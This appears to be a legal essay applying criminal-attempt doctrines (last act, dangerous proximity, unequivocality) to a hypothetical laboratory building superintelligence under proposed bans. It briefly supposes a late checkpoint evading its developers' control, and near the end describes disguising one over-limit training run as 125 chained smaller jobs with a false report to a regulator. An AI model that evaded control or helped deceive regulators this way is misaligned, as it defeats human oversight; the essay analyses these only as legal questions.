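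People do change their minds at the last moment, and most intentions are conditional, as Lippke's *Attempts and Renunciations* (2015) explains in setting out the argument. A robber may plan to enter the bank unless he sees a guard or loses his nerve, and he may not know all his own conditions. A court that convicts him in the car park is partly predicting what he would have done, but Alexander and his co-authors think the law should punish people only for what they have done.

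The managers of the example laboratory probably attach more conditions to their plan than most criminals do. They may intend to finish the programme only if the evaluations look safe, the money lasts and no competitor finishes first. They have also scheduled regular meetings to reconsider the plan.

Simons, in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?* (2010), gives the example of a terrorist who plans to bomb an aircraft but is confident that the device cannot go off until he pushes a switch. Under the theory, he would be immune from any criminal penalty until he pushes it. Simons calls this position "precariously proximate to the precipice of the preposterous". He also notes that it is less lenient than it looks, because someone who carries a loaded gun and realises that he might drop it has already unleashed a risk, although a smaller one than he would by firing.

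Lippke would instead put a "buffer zone" around serious harms. A sniper lying in wait outside his rival's house would be liable for attempted murder, but he could escape punishment by convincing a court that he had given up the plan voluntarily. Lippke accepts that some people who would have stopped will be unable to prove it, but thinks the buffer zone is justified anyway.

This seems a better rule for snipers than the last-act test. But it depends on a defence of renunciation, which federal courts do not allow once someone has taken a substantial step. Without that defence, a manager who approved an early stage of the programme could not escape liability by later renouncing it, so the argument for waiting is stronger in federal court than Lippke's reply suggests.

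### Why the last act is no longer necessary but still enough

Courts stopped requiring the last act because the requirement lets off people who come within seconds of a serious crime. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission gives the example of a would-be killer whose pistol slips from his hand before he can pull the trigger. Some crimes also take several acts, and in *Rex v White* (1910) the court held that completing one of a series of acts intended to kill is attempted murder, even if that act alone would not kill. Otherwise a poisoner who planned to use ten small doses could give nine of them without attempting murder. In *Regina v Gullefer* (1990), Lord Lane observed that Parliament could have put the Eagleton test into the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 but had not.

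But a person who has done the last act is still guilty of an attempt. Section 5.01(1)(b) of the Model Penal Code applies to crimes that require a particular result, such as murder. Someone attempts such a crime if he does anything with the purpose of causing the result, or believing that it will follow, "without further conduct on his part". The obvious case is a man who shoots at his neighbour and misses. The prosecution does not also have to prove that he took a substantial step.

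The words about belief create an exception to the usual rule that an attempt requires purpose. Suppose a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance on its cargo, and the bomb fails. He did not want the passengers to die, but he believed they would, so he has attempted to murder them. Similarly, a manager who wanted only a better coding assistant could be guilty if he started the last stage of training believing that it would, not merely might, produce a superintelligent system.

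States that adopt the Code can narrow this provision. New Jersey's model jury charge mentions only the purpose of causing the result and leaves out belief. Congress would have the same choice if it wrote an attempt provision for superintelligence.

### Whether a training run proceeds by itself

When the managers launch the main run, 200,000 chips begin about 58 days of computation. A prosecutor might compare the launch to lighting a long fuse. Whether the comparison works depends on how much people have to do after the launch.

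Meta's experience with its largest Llama 3 model partly supports the prosecutor. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the job stopped 466 times during 54 days of pretraining, or about nine times a day. Faulty hardware caused most of the unexpected stops. Software restarted the run nearly every time, and people had to intervene significantly by hand only three times, about once every 18 days.

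But Meta's staff also made changes unrelated to faults. Partway through the run they increased the share of non-English text and mathematics, added more recent web pages and used less of the data that had turned out to be poor. Towards the end they used six stages to extend the length of text the model could handle, moving on only when tests showed that it had adapted. They then put it through six rounds of post-training and collected new data for each.

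A newer run needed more help. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi described it in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Every half hour, software checked for sudden rises in the model's prediction error and restarted the run from a saved copy if it found a large one. During pretraining of the team's largest model, the run went back further than the latest saved copy 40 times. The team does not separately count the rollbacks that engineers ordered, but at least one stretch of the run depended on them. The software restarted from the same copy more than 40 times and kept hitting the same problem, and the run got past it only after a rollback to an earlier copy. The team had set no limit on these restarts so that an engineer would notice and decide how far to go back. Without the engineer, the run might have repeated the same few hundred steps indefinitely.

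The team also changed the data mixture just under halfway through pretraining. It then ran four further stages on more carefully chosen text, with 30 restarts and three rollbacks, before spending about 13 days on post-training.

Neither run was as large as the one in the example. K2-Horizon's pretraining took about 2×10^24 operations by a common rule of thumb, the same as the example laboratory's largest scaling experiment. Larger runs may have more or fewer problems, and the companies that conduct them rarely publish such detailed accounts.

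The need for repairs alone would probably not keep the managers from meeting the last-act test. A bomber who knows that he may have to relight the fuse has still done the last thing he planned to do. Changing the data is more like a further act, at least when the managers know from the start that they will have to do it.

What the managers must do at each checkpoint depends on how the laboratory sets up the run. If the run continues unless somebody stops it, they can let it finish by doing nothing. If it halts after each tenth until somebody approves the next, they must act nine more times after the launch to finish it. A laboratory could therefore postpone its last act by requiring more approvals. This loophole is fairly benign, since it gives the managers more chances to stop.

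Post-training is the clearest reason not to treat the launch as the last act. When the managers launch the main run, they know that it will produce only a base model and that somebody will have to start another stage of training. Unless they expect the base model itself to be superintelligent, they do not believe the launch will produce superintelligence without further conduct on their part.

Alexander and colleagues would ask whether the managers believed they could still stop the run. To stop it, the managers have to issue a command, whereas the gunman only has to refrain from firing. If the managers recognised even a small chance that a late checkpoint would evade their control before they could act, then on Simons's reading of the theory they had already unleashed a small risk by letting the run continue.

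Software may soon take over more of the work that follows a launch. In *AutoRL* (2026), AI agents supervised another model's reinforcement learning and changed the process mid-run, without a restart. They repaired the program that graded the model's answers and adjusted a setting that limits how far training can move the model from its earlier behaviour.

If the example laboratory left everything after the launch to such agents, including post-training, the launch would be the managers' last act, and they would be in much the same position as Stonehouse. The more of its work a laboratory automates, the earlier its managers reach their last act.

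In the example as it stands, people still start each stage, so the last act for the result offence is starting post-training at stage 5, or starting its final round if there are several. The test matters little for the activity offence, because the managers complete that crime by engaging in the activity. For the threshold offence, the last act is launching the main run, which passes 10^25 operations within a day.

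### Stopping a run without a conviction

The last act comes very late for the result offence. The laboratory has done more than four-fifths of its computation by the time stage 5 begins. If it divided its 12 days of post-training into six equal rounds, the managers would do their last act only about two days before the system was finished. Anyone who believes that superintelligence could cause irreversible harm will object that the police should not have to wait so long.

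Defenders of the test can reply that the government can stop a training run without convicting anyone. Alexander and Ferzan (2012), in *Danger*, argue that the state should not stretch the criminal law to reach people who are dangerous but have not yet done anything culpable. They would instead let it restrict such people's liberty preventively, under separate principles. Lippke doubts that this would differ much from punishment, and asks whether the authorities could detain someone indefinitely if he refused to give up his plan. Those doubts have much less force when the restriction is an order to switch off chips.

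Legislators have already proposed such powers. Clause 26 of the British draft would allow the Home Secretary to order a laboratory to stop. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described a bipartisan US bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous. Defying an emergency shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

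The American bill might not cover the example laboratory, because it would generally apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and this company does not sell its system. Even if the bill did apply, 12 days of defiance would cost at most $240 million, which managers who expected to own a superintelligent system might be willing to pay. Congress could deal with that by making it a crime to disobey the order. Prosecutors could then charge a completed offence, and no court would have to identify the last act.

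A shutdown order would also have to cover the saved copies of the model. If the government stopped the main run at its ninth checkpoint and did nothing else, the managers would not have attempted the result offence under the last-act test, and they could resume from that checkpoint on somebody else's chips.

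## Tests of nearness to the completed crime

Courts that find the last-act test too lenient often ask instead how near the accused had come to completing the crime. They disagree about how near is enough, and they do not always make clear what kind of nearness they mean. This rarely matters with a gunman, who is usually close in distance, time and what he still has to do. A training run can be close in one of these ways and far off in another.

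### Holmes's factors

The American version of the test comes mainly from three opinions by Oliver Wendell Holmes. In the first case, William Kennedy had put rat poison on a moustache cup belonging to Albert Learoyd, who had fired him from his farm. The poison was on the underside of the bar that keeps the drinker's moustache dry. Kennedy's lawyers objected that the indictment did not allege a dose large enough to kill.

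In *Commonwealth v. Kennedy* (1897), Holmes rejected the defendant's objection. He wrote that the aim of the law is to prevent harmful results, not to punish sins, so an act must come "pretty near" to the result before it is punishable. But he thought liability could begin further from the result in this case than for a lighter crime, because murder is grave, poison frightens people, and nobody can be sure what a given dose will do.

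The second case was about arson. Lincoln Peaslee, a carriage painter in Beverly, Massachusetts, was in debt and had insured his goods for much more than they were worth. He filled a room of his workshop with turpentine, wood shavings and boxes, and left a candle on a shelf about six feet away. To start the fire, somebody had to stand the candle in a pan of turpentine and light it. The candle would burn for three or four hours before the turpentine caught. Peaslee offered an employee $25 and then $50 to do this, but the man refused. Later they drove towards the building together, and a quarter of a mile away Peaslee said he had changed his mind.

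In *Commonwealth v. Peaslee* (1901), a Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court case, Holmes called the line between preparation and attempt "a question of degree". Preparation that came very near to the crime could be an attempt, even though the accused could still back out, because the intention to finish would make the crime probable. Merely collecting the materials would be too remote. If Peaslee had planned to light the candle himself, the prosecution had to show that he meant to do it soon, at a time and place where he could. The court set his conviction aside because the indictment left out his offer to the employee. Holmes had no doubt that a jury could have convicted Peaslee if the indictment had included the offer, but he left open whether the crime would have been attempt or solicitation (asking someone else to commit a crime).

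In 1912, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court land-fraud case *Hyde v. United States*, Holmes wrote the phrase that gave the test its name: "There must be dangerous proximity to success." He thought that people who agreed to murder a man fifty miles away and bought a pistol to do it had conspired but had not attempted murder.

Likelihood of success is also a factor in Holmes's test, though he seems to apply it inconsistently. In *Peaslee* a high probability counted towards guilt, but in *Kennedy* the uncertainty of the result did. The two opinions are consistent if they concern different kinds of doubt. Peaslee benefited from doubt about whether he would go through with the fire. Kennedy had already planted the poison, so doubt about whether the dose would kill did not help him.

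The laboratory's managers can point to both kinds of doubt. They may decide against the next stage, and even if they approve every stage, the finished system may not be superintelligent. On this reading of Holmes, only the chance that they would have stopped counts in their favour.

### New York's cases

One January day in the 1920s, four men drove around the Bronx looking for Charles Rao, whom they expected to be carrying a payroll of about $1,200. Two of them had guns, and Charles Rizzo's job was to point Rao out. They looked for him at the bank and at several building sites. Police officers followed them and arrested all four as Rizzo ran into a building. Rao was not there, and apparently nobody had yet withdrawn the money from the bank.

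New York's highest court reversed Rizzo's conviction for attempted robbery. In *People v. Rizzo*, Crane (1927) wrote that acts are an attempt only if they are so near to the crime that "in all reasonable probability" it would have happened "but for timely interference". Rizzo and the three men with him had not come that near, because they were still looking for someone to rob. Crane nevertheless congratulated the police on preventing a serious crime. The other three men had not appealed, so their convictions stood, and Crane could only suggest that the district attorney take their cases to the Governor.

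In 1988 a man named Acosta went further. He ordered cocaine, let the courier into his flat, looked at the goods and sent them away because the quality was bad. Judge Kaye, writing for the same court in 1993, restored his conviction for attempted possession because all he had left to do was accept the drugs, "an act entirely within his or her control". She distinguished an earlier case, *People v. Warren*, in which two buyers had agreed in a hotel room to purchase about half a pound of cocaine. The exchange was due to happen hours later in another part of town, the sellers did not have enough cocaine with them, and the buyers did not have enough money. So much still had to happen that the buyers had not attempted possession.

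Even judges sometimes confuse the tests. In *People v. Acosta*, the trial judge mistakenly gave the jury the federal "substantial step" test, as Judge Smith noted in dissent.

Rejecting the cocaine did not give Acosta a defence either. New York allows a defence of renunciation, but he kept trying to buy cocaine, so he had abandoned only that delivery. Managers who evaluate a checkpoint, find it disappointing and scrap it for a bigger training run would be in much the same position.

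New York still uses the nearness test. In *People v Lendof-Gonzalez* (Feinman 2020), the state's highest court reaffirmed it and again declined to adopt the substantial-step test. The jailed defendant had offered the man in the next cell a house if he would kill the defendant's wife and mother-in-law with drugs. He gave the man an address, told him where to find a hidden set of keys and later showed him a draft suicide note. The man never intended to carry out the plan and took it to the authorities. The majority held that all of this was planning, since nobody had obtained the drugs, found the keys or watched the house.

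Judge Rivera dissented, arguing that the prisoner had done everything his plan required of him and that, under the majority's reasoning, paying one dollar in advance would have made him guilty. She has a point, because a man in a cell can do little more than write notes. The majority's rule would also protect the laboratory's managers. If they signed an order to launch the main run and the engineer who received it went to the police, they could argue that they too had only planned.

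The most recent decision is harder to reconcile with *Rizzo*. In March 2026 an appeal court upheld the attempted kidnapping conviction of a 59-year-old man who had arranged by text message to meet a young girl at an athletic field. A police sergeant had written the girl's messages. The man told the police that, because of the cameras, he would not have done anything sexual at the field, but that he had hoped to arrange a meeting somewhere less public. Fisher (2026), in *People v Hall*, nevertheless concluded that he had come dangerously close to abducting her. Like the payroll robbers, he had no victim within reach. The difference may be that he thought he had arrived where she was, whereas Rizzo knew that he was still searching.

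### England's test

Attempts under the British bill would fall under the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, which requires an act "more than merely preparatory" to the offence. Section 1, which contains this test, does not mention the gravity of the offence or the chance of success, and a person can be guilty of attempting something impossible. So managers could have attempted to build superintelligence even if their methods could never have produced it.

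The judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a conviction, and the jury then decides, as a question of fact, whether the act went far enough. Two juries could therefore disagree about identical training runs without either making a legal mistake. The Act covers only England and Wales, so a ban for the whole United Kingdom would have to work with more than one law of attempt.

The Court of Appeal interpreted these words in a series of cases over the Act's first fifteen years. In *R v Jones* (1990), a man whose lover had left him for someone else bought a shotgun, sawed off the barrel, disguised himself and got into the other man's car. He pointed the loaded gun at the man, who grabbed it and escaped. Jones's lawyers argued that he still had to release the safety catch, put his finger on the trigger and pull it. The court upheld his conviction for attempted murder. It held that buying,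 shortening and loading the gun and going to find the man were preparatory, but pointing the gun at him went beyond preparation.

Gullefer, whose appeal was also reported in 1990, had bet £18 on a greyhound. When he saw it was losing, he ran onto the track and waved his arms at the dogs, hoping the stewards would void the race and the bookmakers would have to return the stakes. He had not attempted to steal the £18, because he still had to go to the bookmaker and ask for it. Lord Lane said that an attempt begins when the accused embarks on "the crime proper".

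In *R v Campbell* (1991), the police arrested a man within a yard of a post-office door. He was carrying an imitation gun and a threatening note, and he admitted planning a robbery but said he had given up the idea. The court quashed his conviction for attempted robbery because he had never gone inside.

According to LawTeacher's 2019 summary of *R v Geddes*, someone found Gary Geddes in the toilets of a school with which he had no connection, and he discarded a rucksack containing a knife, rope and masking tape as he left. A jury convicted him of attempted false imprisonment, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 1996 because he had not spoken to or approached any pupil. The judges had little doubt about his intention, but they asked whether he had actually tried to commit the offence or had only got ready and put himself in a position to do so.

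Many people find the results in *Campbell* and *Geddes* alarming. In 2007 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, proposed a new offence of criminal preparation that would have covered such cases, but it dropped the proposal two years later. Defence lawyers still cite *Geddes*, as they did in *R v Mathieson* (2018), although the trial judge in that case found enough evidence of attempted rape.

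The English test can be harder for prosecutors to meet than New York's. Feinman's opinion cites *People v. Naradzay*, in which New York's highest court upheld the attempted murder conviction of a man who stood steps from his intended victims' property with a loaded shotgun. Campbell, who had only an imitation gun, went free although he was about as close to his target.

### Four ways to measure the distance

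A prosecutor could measure how near the example laboratory is to a superintelligent system by the computation it has used, the days left, the decisions people still have to make, or the remaining gap in capability. These measures give very different results at the fifth of the ten checkpoints, halfway through the main run.

By then the run has used 5×10^26 operations. The scaling experiments used another 10^25, which brings the total to 5.1×10^26, or 42% of the 1.21×10^27 the laboratory planned.

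About 41 days remain, 29 for the main run and 12 for post-training. Whether that is a small part of the programme depends on which step counts as its start. If the experiments took 58 days on a fraction of the chips and the main run followed immediately, the managers are 68% of the way through a schedule of about 127 days. If they spent a year before that obtaining the chips, and that year is included, they are 92% of the way through.

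Suppose the run halts at each checkpoint until the managers approve the next tenth. They then have to make eleven decisions: one to launch the run, one at each of the first nine checkpoints and one to start post-training. When the run reaches the fifth checkpoint, they have made five and have six left. But if the run continues unless somebody stops it, the only decision they still have to make at that point is to start post-training.

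The programme's figures do not determine the model's capability, so suppose also that the staff test the model on 100 kinds of work, and that a court would call a system superintelligent if it outperformed the best human experts at 51 of them. The laboratory's previous product, which is fully trained, outperforms them at 30. The half-trained base model outperforms them at only 10, because it has had no post-training. By this measure, the new model is about a fifth of the way to superintelligence and is less capable than the previous product.

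| Point in the programme | Compute used | Days left | Decisions left if the run halts at each checkpoint | Decisions left if the run continues by default | Kinds of work at which the new model beats experts (51 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the launch | 1% | about 70 | 11 | 2 | no model yet |
| Fifth checkpoint | 42% | about 41 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Tenth checkpoint | 83% | about 12 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

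The disagreement continues as the run progresses. At the tenth checkpoint, the laboratory has done most of its computation and has one decision left, but the model's capability is still less than halfway to superintelligence. Almost all of the remaining improvement would have to come in the last 12 days.

Compute is the easiest of these measures to check, but it has the least to do with the decided cases. The compute a developer has used is a bit like the distance a robber has travelled. In R v Campbell, the defendant got within a yard of the door of the post office he was accused of trying to rob, and the Court of Appeal still quashed his conviction for attempted robbery.

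There is more support for treating delay as a factor, since Holmes wanted an intention to act "without much delay" and a gap of several hours counted against the prosecution in *Warren*. Forty-one days is far longer than the delay in either case. Still, a slow method should not be a defence in itself. A poisoner whose victim will take six weeks to die has done everything he needs to do on the first day. A long wait matters mainly because people can change their minds during it, or because the police can intervene without rushing.

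That makes the number of decisions left a better guide to how a New York court would reason. Acosta had one step left, and it was up to him. The robbers still had to find Rao, and the prisoner's plot depended on things that nobody had done. But the count is easy to manipulate. Jones's lawyers got to three by dividing the firing of a gun into separate movements, and a laboratory can schedule as many approvals as it likes. A court would do better to ask whether each approval is a real decision. If the managers had approved each of the first four checkpoints within an hour and without discussion, six more meetings like those would not mean they were far from finishing the system.

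The capability gap is closest to what worries legislators. It is also the hardest to prove, because a prosecutor would need to show what the model can do now and what the remaining training would add, and scaling experiments may not predict the added capability well. A court would probably treat the low score at the fifth checkpoint as unimportant if the laboratory's staff expected post-training to close the gap, but the score would be good evidence for the defence if they had no idea whether it would.

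For the result offence, a New York court could reasonably convict at the fifth checkpoint if the run continues by default and the managers expect it to succeed. An acquittal seems likelier if the run halts at each checkpoint and the managers seriously reconsider it. By the start of post-training, it would be hard to argue that they were not dangerously near to completing the offence.

An English court would probably draw the line earlier, at the launch of the main run. English judges care more about whether the accused has begun the crime itself than about how much remains to be done. The managers' lawyers could cite *Gullefer* and compare the main run to his running onto the track, and post-training to the visit to the bookmaker. But Gullefer had not begun to take any money. The main run produces the base model from which the laboratory will make the finished system, so anyone who launches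 it has started to make that system, though a jury could disagree.

A threshold offence leaves much less to argue about. Once the managers launch a run that will pass 10^25 operations in 14 hours, they are very near the completed crime in both countries. Just before the launch, when the engineers have loaded the job and are waiting for the scheduled time, *Naradzay* would help a New York prosecutor, while *Campbell* would help an English defence lawyer.

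### Chips and data but no run

At the end of stage 1, the laboratory has 200,000 chips, electricity and training text. In the terms of English law, it has equipped itself, as Geddes had with the knife and rope in his rucksack. Geddes had even gone to the place where he meant to commit the crime. If he was only getting ready, the laboratory seems to be as well. Its equipment costs billions more than his, but that is evidence of commitment, not of nearness to the completed crime.

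English common law also had an offence of procuring materials for crime, which a prosecutor might have used until the 1981 Act abolished it.

Part of the comparison counts against the laboratory. Geddes needed a child to come within reach, and Rizzo needed to find Rao, but the laboratory does not need to find anyone. Its managers can start training whenever they choose, so they control every remaining step, as Acosta did. But Acosta had the drugs in front of him and had only to keep them, while the laboratory still has about 70 days of training to do after the experiments end. Campbell's case also suggests that control is not enough in England, since nothing prevented him from opening the door.

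Evidence of a plan can help a court decide whether an ambiguous act was preparation or an attempt. An update to a criminal-law textbook (Oxford University Press, 2018) quotes a New Zealand court, which said that a merely preparatory act remains so however clear the intention, but that an act is easier to classify correctly when one knows the plan it belongs to. Suppose the engineers copy the training text onto the cluster one evening. This might pass for routine maintenance if the jury did not also have the schedule, which could show that the launch was due at nine the next morning. New Zealand's statute is worded differently from the English one, but the court's reasoning does not seem to depend on the wording.

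However, the schedule probably could not turn the purchase of the chips into an attempt, because it would show that nearly two months of experiments had to come first.

### Whether a catastrophe is always near

People who fear superintelligence may object to measuring nearness in this way. If the finished system could kill everyone, they might argue, even a remote step towards it is dangerously near. Holmes gives them some support. He wrote in *Kennedy* that the gravity of a crime can justify starting liability at a more remote point, and in *Peaslee* that the required nearness may vary with the apprehension the crime tends to excite. The argument also makes sense as a matter of risk, since it is reasonable to keep a greater distance from a greater danger.

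Holmes's remark about the gravity of the crime supports less than it first appears to. Kennedy had planted the poison and had nothing left to do, and Holmes said that the decision did not depend on the remark. His other statements point the other way. In his example from *Hyde*, conspirators planning a murder bought a pistol, yet he did not think the purchase was an attempt.

Later courts have found no attempt even when the intended crime was among the most serious. Lendof-Gonzalez wanted two people dead. In *Commonwealth vs. Kerry Van Bell* (2009), the evidence showed that the defendant intended and had prepared to rape a child, but the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held, with two judges dissenting, that he had not come near enough to the crime "in time or ability" to be guilty of attempting it. In all these cases, the gravity of the intended crime could reduce how near the defendant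 had to come to completing it, but the prosecution still had to prove some nearness.

Courts need that minimum because the possible harm is so large. Compare a gunman who has an even chance of killing one person with a company whose project might kill all eight billion people alive. The gunman's act has an expected loss of half a life. If something the company did raised the chance of catastrophe by only one in ten billion, the expected loss would be 0.8 of a life, which is worse. Asking a supplier for the price of some chips might raise the risk by that much, and so might teaching a course on machine learning. A court that considered only the harm multiplied by its probability could therefore not distinguish preparation from attempt.

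A court could reasonably give an extinction-level risk more weight than a burglary without taking the multiplication literally. But people disagree more about how grave this harm would be than about how grave murder is, and a judge is poorly placed to settle the question. She might look to the maximum sentence as a sign of what the legislature thought. The American bill would give her little support for treating the harm as exceptionally grave, since its maximum of 20 years is lower than the penalty for murder, while the British draft allows life.

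Public alarm is a worse guide than the gravity of the crime. Holmes's examples of "greatly feared" crimes for which courts had punished very early acts included treason and an Alabama case, decided under slavery, about a Black man's pursuit of someone with intent to commit rape. The fear in that case almost certainly depended partly on who the defendant was. Alarm about AI may be much better founded, but it rises and falls with the news, so under a test based on alarm, a laboratory could not tell from one month to the next what it was allowed to do.

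The gravity of the threatened harm is most useful as a test when the measures of distance disagree. At the fifth checkpoint of a run that continues by default, 41 days remain but only one decision, and a judge has to choose which matters more. The prospect of irreversible harm is a good reason to give more weight to the decision. At stage 1, the measures all place the laboratory far from the completed crime, because it has done none of its training, has months to go and has no new model. A judge who found an attempt at that stage would be relying almost entirely on gravity.

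## The unequivocality test

A court has to know which crime someone intended before it can measure how close he came to committing it. With the example laboratory, intent is likely to be the main dispute. The unequivocality test requires the conduct itself to show the criminal purpose, and under its strict version a confession can't make up for ambiguous conduct.

The test comes from New Zealand. The New Zealand Herald (1924) reported the trial of Arthur Barker, who had written to a boy and then met him. The boy's father had seen the letter, and a detective and a policeman stopped Barker at the meeting. He later admitted that he had intended an indecent assault. His lawyer argued that intention alone was not a crime.

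Sir John Salmond, one of the four appeal judges, had proposed a test for such cases in a 1902 textbook. A criminal attempt, he wrote, "has criminal intent upon its face", and if an act looks innocent, outside evidence of the person's purpose cannot make it punishable. In *R v Barker* he applied this test and decided that Barker's conduct met it. The court upheld the conviction. The New Zealand Herald's *A Technical Offence* (1924) reports that Mr Justice Stringer, who had also sat on the appeal, called the offence purely technical and put Barker on probation for a year.

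Salmond's example was a man who buys a box of matches, meaning to burn a haystack. He has not attempted arson, because people buy matches for many reasons. He has attempted it if he goes to the haystack, lights a match and blows it out when he sees that someone is watching.

Ten years later, in *Attempts to Commit Crimes* (1934), the Cambridge lawyer J. W. C. Turner gave the test its best-known illustration, a silent film of everything the accused did, stopped at the moment of his arrest. If the audience can give only one reasonable answer when asked what he was trying to do, he has attempted it.

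Salmond allowed some words to count. Barker's letter was part of what he did to bring about the meeting, while his confession only described his purpose afterwards. Without the letter, a film of a man meeting a boy would probably have proved little.

### The case for ignoring confessions

Many lawful acts look sinister once people know, or think they know, what the person intended. Under Salmond's test, someone who has done only what innocent people do every day cannot be convicted of an attempt, whatever he has told his friends or the police. This protection matters most when the evidence of intent is unreliable. Police can extract false confessions, informers can lie, and jurors can assume the worst about a defendant with a criminal record.

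An American federal court had these dangers in mind in *United States v. Oviedo* (1976). Oviedo had sold an undercover agent a legal powder that he called heroin. The jury decided that he had believed it was heroin and convicted him of attempting to distribute the drug. The appeal court reversed the conviction because he might just as well have been cheating the buyer. It said the acts in an attempt should be "unique rather than so commonplace" that law-abiding people also do them. Ireland's Law Reform Commission explains in a 2008 consultation paper that the court wanted to protect the innocent from inferences based on unreliable testimony and the defendant's history.

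Another argument for the test is based on harm. *Crossing the Line into Crime* (Jacobs, 2011), a dissertation on New Zealand's law of attempt, links the test to the view that an attempt does harm by alarming the community. An ambiguous act, such as buying matches, does not cause that alarm.

A large laboratory has good reason to want this protection. Its staff write thousands of messages a day, and some are boastful or careless. If one engineer tells a friend that the new cluster is for building superintelligence, it would be unfair to treat everyone who helped buy the chips as part of an attempt.

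### Why New Zealand abandoned the test

The test also protected people whose criminal purpose was clear. In *R v Moore* (1936), an elderly man invited a child into his hut. Conclusive evidence showed that his purpose was criminal, but the court found no attempt because the invitation, taken by itself, could have been innocent.

*Campbell and Bradley v Ward* (1955) had the same outcome. One of the accused climbed into someone else's car and admitted he meant to steal the battery. Getting into a car is consistent with other aims, so he had not attempted theft. The judge, F. B. Adams, was unhappy with the law he had to apply. Parliament had required only that an act not be too remote from the crime, and Salmond had offered his test as a way of deciding that. Later judges had turned the test into a second requirement, so the prosecution now had to prove both nearness and unequivocality. The case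 note *Proximity in Criminal Attempts*, written while Parliament was considering a repeal, calls the result absurd.

The Court of Appeal softened the test a little in *R v Mackie* (1957). According to the headnote in the New Zealand Law Reports, a judge should consider a series of acts together, up to and including the last one. Parliament then removed the requirement of an unequivocal act in the Crimes Act 1961. Under section 72, an act close enough to the intended offence may be an attempt "whether or not there was any act unequivocally showing the intent".

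The legal scholar Glanville Williams made the best-known criticism of the test. He imagined a man kneeling beside a corn stack with a pipe in his mouth and matches in his hand. Even if other evidence proves that he means to burn the corn, the act is ambiguous, because he might be about to light his pipe. A defence lawyer can find an innocent explanation for almost any act. Turner's version partly meets this objection because it requires that the act have only one *reasonable* explanation. But lighting the pipe is also a reasonable explanation, so an honest audience would still have to acquit.

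A related problem, as Jacobs notes, is that a person can do everything he planned and still not meet the test. For example, a film of a poisoner stirring arsenic into tea looks like a film of someone adding sugar.

New Zealand's courts have since moved a long way in the other direction. In *Criminal Attempts*, Briggs (2018) describes a case in which a father found a man called Johnston in his backyard one evening. Johnston was wearing dark clothes and carrying a torch, a few metres from the detached room where the father's 16-year-old daughter slept. He said he had come to commit burglary. The prosecution relied on his two earlier convictions for sexual violation, and on what a fellow prisoner and a flatmate recalled of his talk about teenage girls. The Supreme Court agreed that he had attempted sexual violation. The verdict may well have been right, but it depended on the kind of evidence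 that worried the judges in *Oviedo*.

### Where the wording survives

Wisconsin's attempt statute still requires acts that "demonstrate unequivocally, under all the circumstances" both that the accused intended the crime and that he or she would have committed it if nothing had intervened. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State v. Stewart* (1988). Walter Stewart and a companion blocked a man's way out of a Milwaukee bus shelter. The companion offered to sell the man cigarettes, and then both demanded change, Stewart more and more loudly. Stewart reached into his coat, and his companion told him to put the gun away. A third man came in and said they should go, and they left.

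Stewart's lawyer argued that he had been begging. The court used Turner's image of a film, stopped it just before the third man entered, and found that Stewart had attempted robbery. But the court's film had sound, and without it Stewart might have appeared to be reaching for the cigarettes.

The court also read the probable desistance test into the statute, asking whether Stewart was likely to stop of his own accord. That reading is still the law in Wisconsin, according to the annotations in Justia's *2025 Wisconsin Statutes & Annotations* (2025). The prosecution does not have to prove that anything interrupted the accused. The Wisconsin judges quote California's Supreme Court, which had taken the same view in *People v. Dillon* (1983), holding that an attempt is under way once any rational person who saw the acts would expect the crime to follow unless something intervened.

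Neither state's attempt law would govern a federal ban on superintelligence, but the decisions matter because the Ninth Circuit's instruction for federal juries uses similar language, which a judge in California would have to interpret. If she followed *Stewart*, she would let the jury hear what the managers said to each other while they worked, and ask whether the managers were likely to carry on. Italy's penal code has similar wording, and according to the Law Reform Commission, Italian courts let a confession settle what an ambiguous act meant.

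### A silent film of the laboratory

Suppose an audience watches the example programme without hearing anyone explain it. In stage 1, lorries deliver chips and electricians connect them, as they would for a company that rents out computing power. In stage 2, engineers run twenty small training jobs, and in stage 3 they start a very large one. The software adjusts the model to predict text, whatever the managers hope the model will become. A company that wanted only a better coding assistant could use the same code on the same data.

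Judging the whole series of acts together, as in *Mackie*, would not help much. Ray the locksmith's acts become more suspicious when a jury sees them in order, because few innocent people make a safe-cracking tool and then park next to a coin shop. But an ordinary AI developer also buys chips, then runs experiments, then launches a main run.

The evaluations at stage 4 are ambiguous for a different reason. The staff might test whether a checkpoint can break into military networks because they hope it can, or because they want to make sure it can't, as careful developers do.

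Post-training is more revealing because the staff choose the tasks. If they spend most of stage 5 rewarding the model for designing and running AI experiments without help, the audience can reasonably conclude that they want it to automate AI research. That would be strong evidence of an attempt to build a system with one of the American bill's forbidden traits, but it would not prove an attempt to build superintelligence, since a company might want an automated researcher simply to save on salaries.

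At stage 6, observers might wonder why a company spent billions on a system and never sold it. The company could be using the system to trade shares.

Under the strict test, the managers have probably not attempted the result offence at any stage. They might finish the whole programme, fall just short of superintelligence, and still not be guilty of an attempt. This is a serious objection to using the test for this kind of offence.

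### Conduct that would show its purpose

In Salmond's haystack example, the man reveals his intent by blowing out the match. A laboratory might reveal its intent by hiding what it was doing, for example by lying to a regulator. Secrecy alone would not be enough, because AI companies already keep their training compute secret for commercial reasons.

Suppose the American pause were in force, with its limit of 10^25 operations, and the laboratory told the government that it was training 125 separate models with 8×10^24 operations each. In fact, each job after the first starts from the model the previous one saved, so the engineers are training a single model with 10^27 operations. The training passes the limit less than three hours into the second job. An audience that saw the false report and the queue of linked jobs could tell without a confession that the managers meant to exceed the limit.

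The managers might want superintelligence or a better commercial product than the law allows, and their conduct still would not show which. As in *Campbell*, it shows that they were doing or planning something unlawful, but not that they were attempting the particular crime charged.

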